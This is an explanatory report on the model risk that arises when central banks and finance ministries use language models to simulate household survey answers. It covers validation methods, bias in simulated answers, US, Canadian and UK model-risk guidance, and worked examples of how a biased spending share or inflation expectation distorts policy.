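# Model Risk Management for Policy Institutions That Simulate Households with Language Models

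## What simulated households are and how central banks use them

Central banks set interest rates and explain them in public, and both affect the economy partly through households' decisions. A family that expects prices to rise quickly may buy a car sooner, push for a larger pay rise or fix its mortgage. Central banks therefore try to find out what households expect and how they would react to news, usually by asking them. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, some economists have tried asking a language model, an AI system trained on text that responds to written prompts, to answer as a household would. A language model prompted or trained in this way is a simulated household, and averaging the answers of a few hundred or a few thousand of them produces a simulated survey.

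Simulated households' answers differ from real people's, often consistently in the same direction. This creates model risk, the chance of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or used wrongly. Suppose a finance ministry plans to send households enough money to raise their spending by £10 billion. It needs to know the marginal propensity to consume, which is the share of each extra pound of income that households spend. If simulated households spend 40 pence of each extra pound and real ones spend 20, a ministry that relies on the simulation will send out £25 billion and get £5 billion of spending, half of what it wanted.

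### From persona to survey

Bank of England staff have published one of the clearest methods for simulating households. In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to recreate two rounds of the Bank's Inflation Attitudes Survey, a quarterly survey of UK households. They built personas, which are descriptions of the people the model should simulate, from real respondents' gender, age, income, housing tenure, social class and region. They then gave the model a standing instruction to pretend to be the person described.

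The prompt then gave economic facts. For the February 2023 round, these were recent annual inflation rates of 17% for food, 9.8% for restaurants and cafes, 88% for energy and 5% for everything else, meant to approximate what a real respondent would have picked up from shops and bills. After these came the survey's own question about how prices had changed over the past twelve months, its answer bands, and an instruction to choose one without explaining. The researchers shuffled the bands for each respondent because language models are sensitive to the order of options.

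The model returns a band for each persona in the sample. The researchers converted each band to a number (its midpoint, or 15.5% for "risen by more than 15%") and averaged the numbers using the human survey's weights.

One setting needs more explanation. A language model draws its answer from a probability distribution, and its "temperature" controls how far the draws stray from the likeliest answer. At zero, the same prompt gives nearly the same answer each time. Anesti and colleagues tried seven temperatures on the November 2022 round and scored each one by its distance from the human answers:

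loss = ½ × |difference in means| + ½ × |difference in standard deviations|

The researchers tuned the simulation to human survey answers from the start. They call the survey their human benchmark, meaning the survey answers or recorded behaviour of real people against which a simulation is tested. The highest temperature, 1.5, had the lowest loss, but at that setting a persona's answers to different questions were poorly consistent with one another, and the researchers ran much of their later analysis at a temperature of zero. Above 1.5, the model often returned random strings.

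In *LLM Survey Framework*, Wu, Xi and Xie (2025) drew 200 personas from respondents to a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey. They told the model to answer as of a given date and to write out its reasoning before giving a number. They then showed it news about inflation and asked again. They used the same 200 personas in the control group and in every group that received news.

Utama, Andina and Oktavia, in *Effects of Information Treatments on Household Inflation Expectations in Indonesia*, built personas that were not based on individual respondents. They drew ages, sexes and provinces from target distributions, inferred income from spending, and computed a financial literacy score from education and income. Their prompt also included an example answer to show the required format, with an inflation figure of 4.5%. Before the simulated households received any news, the average answer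 in every group was between about 4.4% and 4.9%. This may be a coincidence, but anyone validating the simulation would want to see it rerun with a different figure in the example.

In all three studies each household answers alone. Some researchers also put simulated households into an artificial economy where they interact.

### The two usual tools

Simulated households are naturally compared with human surveys. *HouseholdBench* (2026) describes the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations, which has run monthly since June 2013 and follows roughly 1,200 to 1,300 household heads for up to twelve months each. It asks them for probabilities as well as single forecasts. Researchers outside the Fed wait nine months for the individual answers to the core questions, and longer for some topics. People drop out of such panels, question wording drifts, and nobody can ask the households of 1995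 a new question, but surveys are still valuable because the answers come from real households.

The other tool is an equation with estimated parameters. Economists summarise a household by its preferences, the trade-offs that its choices reveal, such as between risk and return, now and later, or oneself and others. The standard example is the consumption Euler equation, which links spending over time to interest rates and expected inflation. In its simplest approximate form:

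planned growth in spending = σ × (interest rate − expected inflation − ρ)

Here ρ measures impatience and σ measures how readily the household shifts spending between periods. If σ is 0.5, a one-point rise in expected inflation with no change in the interest rate lowers planned spending growth by half a point, because the household brings purchases forward. Real people depart from this equation in many ways, but a critic can ask which data σ came from and argue for another value.

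A simulated household has no such number to argue about. It has preferences only in the sense that its answers reveal some, so researchers have to run experiments to find out what they are. Anesti and colleagues measured the effect of each fact in their prompt using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. For high energy prices, they compared answers with and without the high energy figure under every combination of the other facts. They then averaged the differences, with a weight of one third for each of the cases where the other facts were all normal or all high, and one sixth for each of the two mixed cases. The result is something like a coefficient, but it applies to one model, one question and one set of prices.

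### Who has used them, and in what capacity

The Bank of England work is staff research. Anesti and colleagues published a revised version in June 2026 as Staff Working Paper No. 1,190, in a series the Bank describes as research in progress, meant to encourage comments and debate. They write that their views are not necessarily those of the Bank or its committees. They propose modest applications, such as helping to design surveys and cross-checking official statistics, and say that results from AI experiments "always require empirical validation".

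Bank Indonesia's study is closer to policy. Utama and colleagues work in its Economy and Monetary Policy Department and wrote for a research network of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Their paper carries a similar disclaimer. Bank Indonesia had stopped its regular household survey of inflation expectations in 2020, during the pandemic, and the researchers wanted a replacement. They simulated 180 households for each quarter from the start of 2018 to mid-2025, 5,400 in all. They split them into a control group and five groups that each received different information, ranging from the current inflation rate to a full account of the bank's policy. With GPT, the full account lowered expectations most, and the researchers recommend that central banks deliver direct, clear and consistent messages. The lack of household survey data after 2019 weakens the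 study, because the researchers had to compare the simulation with a survey of retailers from 2020 on.

Wu and colleagues, who work at the University of Illinois and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, presented their method at a European Central Bank (ECB) conference in March 2026. Their presentation does not mean that the ECB uses the method.

None of these three teams reports a decision that any institution based on simulated households. The closest example is a commercial one from *Banks Send in the Clones* (Wright, 2026), which reports that U.S. Bank tests messages on synthetic audiences and refines its campaigns before launch. Wright also lists Barclays, Lloyds and UBS as members of an AI testing scheme run by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, but firms in that scheme are testing their own systems. Wright mentions no financial conduct or consumer protection regulator that has tested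 its own disclosures on simulated consumers. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that institutions don't do this, since a communications team that tried a draft on a language model would have little reason to publicise it.

Central banks are early in their use of AI. Cova (2026), in *AI readiness in central banks*, a report the BIS published in October, describes AI as gaining significant interest there because it could support a wide range of their activities. Interest was already high in a late 2024 survey, which the BIS summarised in *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes*; 33% of central banks were discussing AI for internal use extensively, 62% moderately and 5% not at all. Actual use is less advanced. The BIS's overview for IFC Bulletin 67 describes the use of generative AI as increasing but often still experimental, and in a survey of central banks reported by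 NDTV, more than 60% of respondents said AI tools do not yet support their core operations.

### The case for the practice

Cost is the first consideration for most users. Wu and colleagues report that a simulated respondent answering once before the news and once after costs about 0.6 cents, compared with $1 to $5 for a person in an ordinary online panel. Their experiment copies one that Weber and colleagues ran on American households between 2018 and 2023. They put the total cost at $40 with simulated respondents, compared with $150,000 to $1 million with people.

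| | Human experiment | Simulated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 15,000 to 20,000 in each of ten waves | 200 in each group, 33 groups over ten waves |
| Responses in all | 150,000 to 200,000 | 6,600 |
| Cost of each | $1 to $5 | about 0.6 cents |
| Total | $150,000 to $1 million | about $40 |

The saving comes from cheaper answers and from needing far fewer of them. Wu and colleagues support the smaller number with a proof. When the same personas appear in both the control and treated groups, chance differences between the groups disappear, so the estimated effect of the news varies no more than under ordinary random assignment, and usually less. The proof is sound, but it covers only random error. The $40 does not include the cost of the human experiment they used to check their results.

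Simulated surveys are also attractive because they are fast. Wright says a bank needs months to test a new credit card in the traditional way. A simulated survey needs no fieldwork and can run whenever the researcher chooses.

Researchers can also survey simulated households as of past dates. Wu and colleagues extended the human experiment from ten waves to more than fifty, going back to 1990, by instructing the model to ignore anything that happened after the survey date. To check that the instruction worked, they asked the personas about famous events, using dates shortly before and after each one. No persona reported knowing of the September 11 attacks in August 2001, and all of them did in October. But in the version presented at the ECB, 5% of the simulated Americans of December 2019 reported knowing of COVID-19, a name that the World Health Organization gave the disease in February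 2020. Information about an event may also affect a model's forecasts even when its answers show no knowledge of the event. Anesti and colleagues more cautiously chose a model whose training data stopped in September 2021, before the surge in prices they wanted to study.

The most ambitious hope concerns policies that nobody has tried. Economists estimate the parameters of an equation from behaviour under past policies, and people may behave differently under new ones. A language model will respond to any scheme that a researcher can describe in words. It will also answer with and without the scheme for the same persona, so that the effect on household *i* is a simple subtraction:

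effect on *i* = answer of *i* with the policy − answer of *i* without it

A researcher can observe how a real household behaves with a policy or without it, but not both under the same conditions. Simulated households can be run both ways, which makes them attractive for testing new policies. However, this is also the use for which a human benchmark is hardest to find, because nobody has yet lived under the policy.

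Users can also point to some encouraging evidence on preferences. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) showed pairs of life stories to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked each which life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. But a model could achieve this without reproducing any of the disagreement among people. If 70% of people prefer the first life, two people picked at random agree 58% of the time, while a model that always picks the majority's favourite is right 70% of the time.

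### Why more draws do not help

Simulated answers cost little, so researchers are tempted to collect more of them. A larger sample reduces random error in the average because answers that are too high offset answers that are too low. But a systematic difference between simulated and real households shifts every answer in the same direction, so collecting more only makes the wrong average look more precise.

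The expected squared error of an average of *n* independent answers is *b*² + *s*²/*n*, where *b* is the systematic difference and *s* is the standard deviation of the draws. Only the second term falls as *n* grows. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) gives an idea of how large *b* can be. Its data cover 14,000 synthetic answers from Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to ten questions on social and political attitudes. On whether government should reduce income differences, both models' answers were more favourable than people's, by 0.48 and 0.47 of a standard deviation of the human answers. By comparison, the random error in an average of a thousand answers would be around 0.03 of a standard deviation.

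Comparing one model with another is not a dependable check either. On whether most people can be trusted, Gemini's average was 0.56 of a standard deviation below the human average and GPT-5-mini's was 0.49 above it, so comparing the two would at least have revealed a problem. On income differences, they agreed almost exactly, and both were wrong. Utama and colleagues count the similarity between their GPT and Gemini results as evidence that simulated households are reliable. But agreement can also mean that two models share an error, and researchers need answers from people to tell which is the case.

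## What model risk guidance requires, and of whom

Banks use models to decide whom to lend to and how much capital to hold, and a bad model can cost them a lot of money. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on managing this risk, usually known by the number of the Fed's letter, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with a shorter text, SR 26-2. The three agencies wrote SR 26-2 for banks and excluded generative AI, but it is still the natural place to look for rules on simulated households.

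### The US guidance of April 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to data and produces quantitative estimates. This excludes spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules without such a theory behind it. The earlier definition, from 2011, was wider. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, notes that the 2011 text lacked the word "complex". The old definition also covered methods with wholly qualitative inputs, provided the output was a number. A simulated survey starts from written descriptions of people and produces an average expected inflation rate, so it would have met that definition.

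How much attention a model deserves depends largely on its materiality, which the agencies judge by the model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much weight its output carries in the bank's decisions. If a model's materiality is low, the bank may simply keep it on a list and watch for changes in how people use it. The attention a model deserves also depends on its inherent risk, which rises with the model's complexity, the number of assumptions behind it and the weakness of its data.

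The agencies add that even a sound and accurate model carries high risk if people misapply it. This could easily happen with simulated households. A team might build a simulation that works well for finding confusing questions in a draft survey, and a year later somebody might quote its inflation figure in a forecast meeting, even though it was built only to test the survey.

The agencies also consider it sound practice to assess aggregate risk, the risk from several models together, because models may share data, assumptions or methods. Suppose three departments of a central bank each run a simulated survey, and the error in each has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two surveys, the error in the average of *k* surveys has a standard deviation of:

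2 × √[(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*]

If the errors are independent, *r* is 0 and averaging the three surveys reduces the error from 2 points to about 1.2. If all three departments use the same commercial language model and *r* is 0.8, the error falls only to about 1.9, so three reports that agree would provide little more evidence than one.

In validation, people able to challenge a model's developers test the model for its intended use. They examine its conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. Where the theory behind a model is hard to assess, the agencies suggest using measures of interpretability or comparing the model with others. For simulated households, agreement between models is weak evidence because two language models can share an error, as Gemini and GPT-5-mini did on income differences.

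Validators also carry out outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with actual outcomes. If errors persistently exceed the limits a bank has set, the bank may have to adjust or rebuild the model. The agencies regard this comparison as especially helpful when a model's design relies heavily on expert judgment. A simulated survey relies heavily on it because someone has to choose the persona's traits, the prompt's wording and the temperature. Comparing the simulated answers with human answers tests all these choices together.

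Validation normally comes before first use. A bank that cannot wait for validation should pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell users about them, and consider restricting the model's use or watching it more closely. After approval the bank monitors the model, because products, customers and markets change.

All this depends on effective challenge, which is critical review by experts with enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. A research seminar at a central bank can supply plenty of expertise and a fair amount of independence, but it can't make anyone change a model.

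Most teams that simulate households use a technology company's model, so the agencies' advice on vendor models is also relevant. A bank that buys a model may never see its code, data or method. The agencies still consider it sound practice for the bank to learn what it can about the model's design, development data and performance, and to keep checking its outputs against outcomes. Anesti and colleagues at the Bank of England had similarly limited access to GPT-3.5 Turbo. They could choose it for its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end, but could not inspect the data.

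Banks do not have to follow the 2026 guidance. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although they may still act against breaches of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The 2011 text was also formally non-binding, but it was more specific. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, it told banks to review or validate each model at least once a year and to have their boards or the boards' delegates review model policies annually. It also called for contingency plans in case a vendor's model became unavailable. The 2026 text contains none of these instructions.

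The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is addressed to the officer in charge of supervision at each regional Reserve Bank. It includes a request to pass the letter on to supervised banks and supervisory staff, but does not mention the Reserve Banks' own economists.

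### The exclusion of generative AI

In a footnote, the agencies call generative and agentic AI models "novel and rapidly evolving" and exclude them from the guidance. Generative AI produces text or other content, and agentic AI also takes actions. A simulated household is generative AI, so it is excluded. The guidance still covers ordinary statistical models and other kinds of machine learning. If a bank used a regression to correct simulated answers with human data, the guidance would arguably cover the regression but not the answers it corrected.

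In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. Agencies use such requests to gather public views, often before they write new rules. The law firm Goodwin, in its May note *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), took the plan as a sign that formal guidance was coming.

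The agencies do not appear to have issued their promised request on AI by early December 2026, so its questions are not yet public. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's note dated 9 July, still described it as planned. On 13 November the agencies extended the comment period for a separate consultation on third-party risk guidance, which matters to anyone who buys in a language model. The Federal Reserve announced the extension in *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

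Meanwhile, acting alone, the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence" (*Super Intelligence*, 2026, a bulletin of 4 November). The OCC uses this term, following a recent executive order, for what US law calls artificial intelligence. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance already covers the rest (OCC, 2026).

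Examiners may use the framework to add AI-specific points to their existing reviews of a bank's risk management. The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

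One of the framework's sixteen components deals with model risk. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, reports that certain principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for these systems, but that a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work. Reasons to do so include rapid changes in a system, answers that vary from run to run, and continuing updates by an outside company, all of which apply to simulated households.

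The component on data is also relevant, because it covers AI-generated data, and a simulated survey consists entirely of such data. An examiner could now raise these points with a bank that tests its advertising on synthetic audiences, as U.S. Bank reportedly does. But the framework creates no new expectations for banks, as Morrison Foerster points out, and the OCC expects to revise it regularly.

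### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada's banking and insurance regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), made the opposite choice about AI. Its *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, expressly includes AI and machine learning methods in its definition of a model. The output has to be useful and meaningful to the people who rely on it, but it does not have to be a number. The guideline does not mention language models by name, but a Canadian bank that used simulated households to make decisions would probably have to treat them as a model.

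Some of OSFI's expectations would be hard to meet with a commercial language model. OSFI expects the data behind a model to represent the population the model is meant to describe, and expects the institution to be able to trace where the data came from. An institution can document the personas it wrote, but it usually cannot find out whose writing trained the language model to answer as a 60-year-old tenant would. OSFI also expects controls on the quality of synthetic data and a record of their origin and use, which would apply if the institution used simulated answers to develop another model.

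Reviewers must be independent of the developers, though they may work for the same institution. OSFI expects institutions to review each new model, and to review it again after a modification, a significant change in the data or a breach of performance limits. It also says institutions should track outside changes, including version updates. This matters for simulated households because a vendor may replace the language model behind a simulation while the prompts stay the same.

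The UK text is older. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023, and it took effect a year later. It applies to UK banks, building societies and the largest investment firms if they have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The PRA's definition of a model covers qualitative as well as quantitative outputs, so it can include a language model more easily than the US definition could, even before the exclusion. One of the statement's five principles is independent validation, which is more demanding for models in higher risk tiers.

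| | United States: SR 26-2 | Canada: E-23 | United Kingdom: SS1/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 17 April 2026 | 1 May 2027 | 17 May 2024 |
| Firms covered | Banks, mainly those with over $30 billion in assets | All federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers and branches of foreign banks | UK banks, building societies and the largest investment firms, if they set capital with their own models |
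| Force | No enforceable standards | Supervisory expectations, scaled to risk | Supervisory expectations, scaled to risk |
| Language models | Outside the scope, as generative AI | Not named, but the definition includes AI methods | Not named, but the definition includes qualitative outputs |
| Validation | Normally before first use, with no set frequency | Independent review of new and modified models, then periodic reviews according to risk | Independent validation, in proportion to the model's risk tier |

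### What policy institutions ask of their own models

All three texts apply to the firms a regulator supervises, not to the regulator itself. This is especially clear in the UK, where the Bank of England is responsible for both SS1/23 and one of the best-documented simulations of households. A large UK bank that built the same simulation would have to check whether SS1/23 covered it, but the Bank's own researchers do not. Similarly, E-23 does not apply to the Bank of Canada, which OSFI does not supervise.

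A central bank could adopt one of these texts voluntarily, but it would have to change the definition of harm. The US and Canadian regulators define model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, such as losses to the institution. If a central bank misjudges what households expect and keeps interest rates too low, most of the harm falls on households, which pay higher prices. The simulation that misled the central bank might show very little exposure when measured as a bank would measure it, such as by the size of a loan portfolio.

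Policy institutions do validate some of their models. Every year the Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate how much large banks would lose in a severe recession, and the results help determine how much capital those banks must hold. Fed staff who did not build the models validate them, and in 2012 the Fed set up a council of outside academics to advise on the process. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal bodies for Congress, reviewed this work in *Additional Actions Could Help Ensure the Achievement of Stress Test Goals* (2016). It found that the Fed had concentrated on the risk in individual models, and recommended that it also manage the risk in the whole system of models that produces the results. The Fed had told banks to consider this aggregate risk since 2011.

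Banks also have a strong reason to look for errors in the Fed's stress test models, because an error can force them to hold more capital. They can pay experts to do the checking. Households have no comparable reason to check a simulated survey, and few would know that it existed, so most of the challenge to the simulation has to come from inside the institution.

In *Challenges for Efficient Internal Model Validation*, a presentation from Spain's central bank to central bank risk managers, González Mosquera (2016) argued that central banks need model validation. He compared central banks with private banks on supervisory requirements and conflicts of interest, then gave reasons that depend on neither: a second reviewer catches mistakes, and somebody should independently reproduce critical calculations and question the assumptions.

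González Mosquera wanted validators to be formally independent of model developers, to take part in approving new models, and to be required to give an explicit opinion with deadlines for improvements. The Banco de España assigned validation to a separate division, though the validators and developers both belonged to its financial risk department. These models rate companies whose debts serve as collateral and measure the risk on the bank's own investments. The presentation does not mention models of households.

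He particularly emphasized replication, which checks whether the developers followed the approved method and forces the validator to understand that method and find its main assumptions. He reported that replication commonly revealed programming errors, weak documentation and data problems.

Replication would probably find similar faults in a simulated survey, but it is harder to do. The validator needs the exact version of the language model, the full prompt, the list of personas, the temperature, and the rule for turning answers into numbers. If the vendor has withdrawn that version, an exact replication may be impossible. At high temperatures the validator can at best reproduce the distribution of answers, because individual answers will differ on each run. A useful replication would also vary details that should not matter, such as the example answer in Bank Indonesia's prompt.

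The UK government has broader rules for its own analysis. In 2012 the Department for Transport cancelled a competition for a major rail franchise after officials found errors in its modelling. A review of models across government followed, and in 2015 HM Treasury published the Aqua Book, its guidance on producing quality analysis. The guidance separates the roles of the commissioner, who needs the analysis for a decision, the analyst, who produces it, and the assurer, who checks it. It also separates verification, which is checking that a model does what its specification says, from validation, which is checking that it suits the decision at hand. A simulated survey could pass verification because every prompt and weight is correct, and still fail validation because its answers do not resemble people's.

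The Aqua Book comes closest to what a policy institution needs, because it treats a model as support for a public decision and does not measure harm by a bank's losses. It would apply to a UK ministry that used simulated households to decide how much to pay real households. However, it is guidance, not law, and it is written for government departments and their agencies, so it does not cover the Bank of England.

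### Whether the principles carry over

SR 26-2 never applied to central banks, so a central bank can ignore its exclusion of generative AI. But the agencies may have had good reasons for the exclusion, and if so, the guidance's principles could also be a poor guide for simulated households.

The Fed's Vice Chair for Supervision, Michelle Bowman, defended the exclusion two weeks after the guidance came out. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026) said that supervisors had gradually applied the old guidance in ways nobody intended, and that technologies like AI "may require a different approach". She expected other risk management and governance practices to support the adoption of generative AI.

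There are also technical reasons. According to Goodwin, a spring 2026 risk report from the OCC named lack of explainability and unsettled validation methods as problems with advanced AI. Simulated households have both problems. A language model has no parameter for a household's patience that a reviewer could question. If a vendor updates the model in June, a central bank's test results from March describe a different system. The company that trained the model also built it for many uses, so there is no design for simulating households that a reviewer could assess.

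Others see less need for a new approach. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argued that examiners already have tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely. OSFI evidently agrees that one set of principles can cover both AI and older methods, since it wrote a single guideline for them. Sullivan & Cromwell make the narrower legal point that AI tools outside the guidance are still subject to the general risk management expectations that apply to every bank. That legal point is correct, but it does not show that the specific tests in the guidance suit a language model.

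The case for applying the principles to simulated households seems stronger than the case against. A central bank that writes rules for its own staff can change them within weeks if they get in the way, so Bowman's concern that broad guidance could discourage banks from innovating applies less. The exclusion also covers systems ranging from customer service chatbots to agents that move money, many of which have no obvious correct output. A simulated survey is easier to judge because real people can answer the same questions. Outcomes analysis does not require knowing how the model works, and effective challenge and materiality do not depend on the technology.

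The requirement for conceptual soundness is hard to apply to simulated households, and this matters most when there are no outcomes to compare, as with an untried tax rebate. A reviewer of a conventional model can then use theory to ask whether the parameters would stay the same under the new policy, but a reviewer of simulated households has much less to rely on. The best available substitute is to test the same model on past policies, or on choices that economists have already studied in people, and then argue that the new case is similar enough to those.

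## Defining the use and how much error it can bear

The Federal Reserve's guidance recommends starting a model's development with a clear statement of purpose. This is especially important when simulating households, because the same simulation can be accurate enough for one use and badly wrong for another. If every simulated answer is too high by the same amount, ten survey questions will still be ranked correctly by their average answer, but the averages themselves will be wrong.

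### Ranking the uses

The risk of a use depends on how much harm a mistake would do and on whether real people will answer the same question before anyone acts, since their answers would expose the mistake. By these criteria, drafting survey questions is the safest of the five main uses and choosing a policy is the riskiest.

| Use | What must be right | What a mistake leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting survey questions | The ranking of candidate questions | A weak question takes up space in the survey |
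| Screening messages | The ranking of messages by their effect | A good message never reaches the test on people |
| Filling gaps in a survey | The average, the distribution around it and the differences between groups | A false picture of what households expect |
| Setting a parameter in a policy model | The size of an average response | Errors in every forecast that uses the parameter |
| Choosing a policy | The response to each option, including untried ones | The wrong policy, or the right one at the wrong size |

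Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, tested the drafting use on an annual survey of Baltimore residents. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the profile and earlier answers of each of 1,271 people, and had it answer 22 questions that the previous year's survey had not asked. They ranked the questions by average answer, and the simulated and human rankings had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Yet the distributions of answers differed detectably on 20 of the 22 questions. For example, 85% of simulated residents said they walked "a few times a week", compared with 16% of real ones. An error like that would ruin a transport forecast but does limited harm to a shortlist of questions. The simulation was worse at ranking questions by how much their answers varied, with a correlation of 0.31. This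 is a weakness because designers want to drop questions that nearly everyone answers the same way.

A central bank with eight draft messages could use simulated households to pick two for a test on people. It can tolerate exaggerated effects if the exaggeration is similar for every message. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, report that exaggeration is common, but false effects are a harder problem. In a comparison they describe, covering 156 published studies, language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A message that has no effect on people could therefore look effective in the simulation. A simple check is to include one or two messages that have already failed with people.

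When simulated households replace a discontinued survey, as in Bank Indonesia's study, the average has to be right because there will be no later human answers to correct it. A simulation can also get the average right but the differences between groups wrong. Suppose tenants expect 6% inflation and owners expect 5%, and the simulation is half a point too high for tenants and half a point too low for owners. If the groups are equally large, the average is right, but the gap between them is two points instead of one. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model's predictions were right 90% of the time and still biased an estimated relationship by roughly 30%.

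To set a parameter or choose a policy, researchers need a response, which is the difference between answers with and without some change. Accurate average answers do not guarantee an accurate response. If answers are two points too high both before and after a tax cut, the errors cancel. If they are accurate before the cut but two points too high after it, the estimated response is off by the full two points. Responses can also be fragile. In *S²-MAS* (2026), a very large simulation of household finances, the same trained model produced a difference in consumption between scenarios of 17,148 yuan when the inputs were in English and 1,194 yuan when they were in Chinese.

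Using simulated households to choose an untried policy is riskier than using them to set a parameter, because economists usually have other estimates of a parameter and will notice a strange value. When there is no human benchmark for a population, *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) recommends treating simulated results as hypotheses and testing them on whatever small human samples researchers can get.

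### How a biased household becomes a wrong policy

A ministry that plans a transfer to households needs to know their marginal propensity to consume, or spending share. What one household spends becomes income for others, who spend part of it in turn. In the simplest textbook model, where prices and interest rates stay fixed, a transfer *T* with spending share *m* adds this much to total spending:

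*T* × *m* + *T* × *m*² + *T* × *m*³ + … = *T* × *m* / (1 − *m*)

Macmillan's *Multiplier Effects of Changes in Government Transfers and Taxes*, a textbook chapter, works through the case where *m* is 0.5. A transfer of $50 billion adds $25 billion in the first round, $12.5 billion in the second, and $50 billion in total.

Now suppose real households have a spending share of 0.05 and simulated ones 0.35, roughly the gap *HouseholdBench* found between the median American household and three leading models on one survey question. A transfer of 100 then adds about 5 to real spending but about 54 in the simulation. A ministry that wants to add 10 and trusts the simulation will send out about 19, and spending will rise by about 1.

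The opposite mistake is worse in some ways. If the simulation gave 0.05 and the true value were 0.35, the ministry would send 190 and add about 102 to spending, ten times what it wanted. The ministry can send more later if it sends too little, but it will struggle to get back money it has already sent.

These figures illustrate how errors grow and are not forecasts. In *The Intertemporal Keynesian Cross*, Auclert, Rognlie and Straub (2024) consider the textbook formula seriously flawed, though they note that fiscal analysts still use it routinely. The formula leaves out the effect of expected future taxes and what households spend in later years from the money they saved. Using data on Norwegian lottery winners, they put the average spending share at just over 0.5 in the year of the win and about 0.18 in the year after. When they add a central bank that responds to inflation, the effect of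 fiscal policy on output shrinks substantially.

The American tax rebates of 2008 show how large the difference can be. Orchard, Ramey and Wieland report in *Micro MPCs and Macro Counterfactuals* that Federal Reserve staff assumed households would spend half of the money within six months. Their own estimate is 30 percent, all of it on motor vehicles. The extra demand pushed up vehicle prices and led other buyers to hold back, so the economists estimate that total consumer spending rose by only 6 cents per dollar of rebate, compared with 43 cents under the textbook formula. In their model, the effect is about 40 cents if households spend the same 30 percent entirely on things that do not last, such as food. A simulation used to size a transfer may therefore need to be right about what households buy as well as how much they spend.

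A fuller model may make the policy error larger or smaller, but it still needs a spending share as an input and cannot correct a biased one.

### Working back to a pass mark

The same formula can tell a validator how accurate the simulation has to be. Suppose the ministry decides that the rise in total spending must be within 20% of its target. If the spending share is wrong by a small amount *e*, the predicted rise is wrong by a proportion of about *e* / [*m* × (1 − *m*)]. Setting that proportion equal to the tolerance and rearranging gives the largest error the ministry can accept:

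largest error in *m* ≈ tolerance × *m* × (1 − *m*)

When *m* is 0.05, this is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about one percentage point. More exactly, if the simulation gives 5%, the real share must be between 4.0% and 5.9%. The ministry can accept a larger error when the share is higher.

| Spending share | Spending added by a transfer of 100 | Largest error for a 20% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 1.0 point |
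| 20% | 25 | 3.2 points |
| 35% | 54 | 4.6 points |
| 50% | 100 | 5.0 points |

A ministry may use the same simulation for a less demanding decision. Suppose it has fixed the size of the transfer and will go ahead if each 100 transferred adds at least 15 to spending. The spending share then only has to be above 13%, so a simulated share of 35% could be 20 points too high without changing the decision. A validator should therefore establish which result would change the decision before setting the pass mark.

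A strict pass mark also requires a large human benchmark. If, for illustration, households' answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average from a sample of *n* people has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × 25 / √*n*. A one-point margin requires about 2,400 people. *HouseholdBench* uses at most 200 people from each test set for any one task, which gives a margin of about 3.5 points, too wide to confirm that a simulation is accurate to within one point.

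An institution that has asked 2,400 people about a transfer has little need to ask simulated households the same question. Hullman and colleagues similarly argue that researchers who could be confident that replacing people with a simulation left their estimates unchanged would no longer need the simulation. Simulated households are more useful for questions the institution has not put to people, but the evidence for using them there is indirect because it comes from their accuracy on other questions.

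### A one-point error in expected inflation

Central banks care about expected inflation partly because it affects the real interest rate that households perceive, which is the interest rate minus the inflation they expect. Suppose actual households expect 3% inflation and simulated households expect 4%. A central bank that trusted the simulation and wanted households to perceive a real rate of 1% would set its rate at 5%. Actual households would then perceive a real rate of 2%, one percentage point higher than the bank intended.

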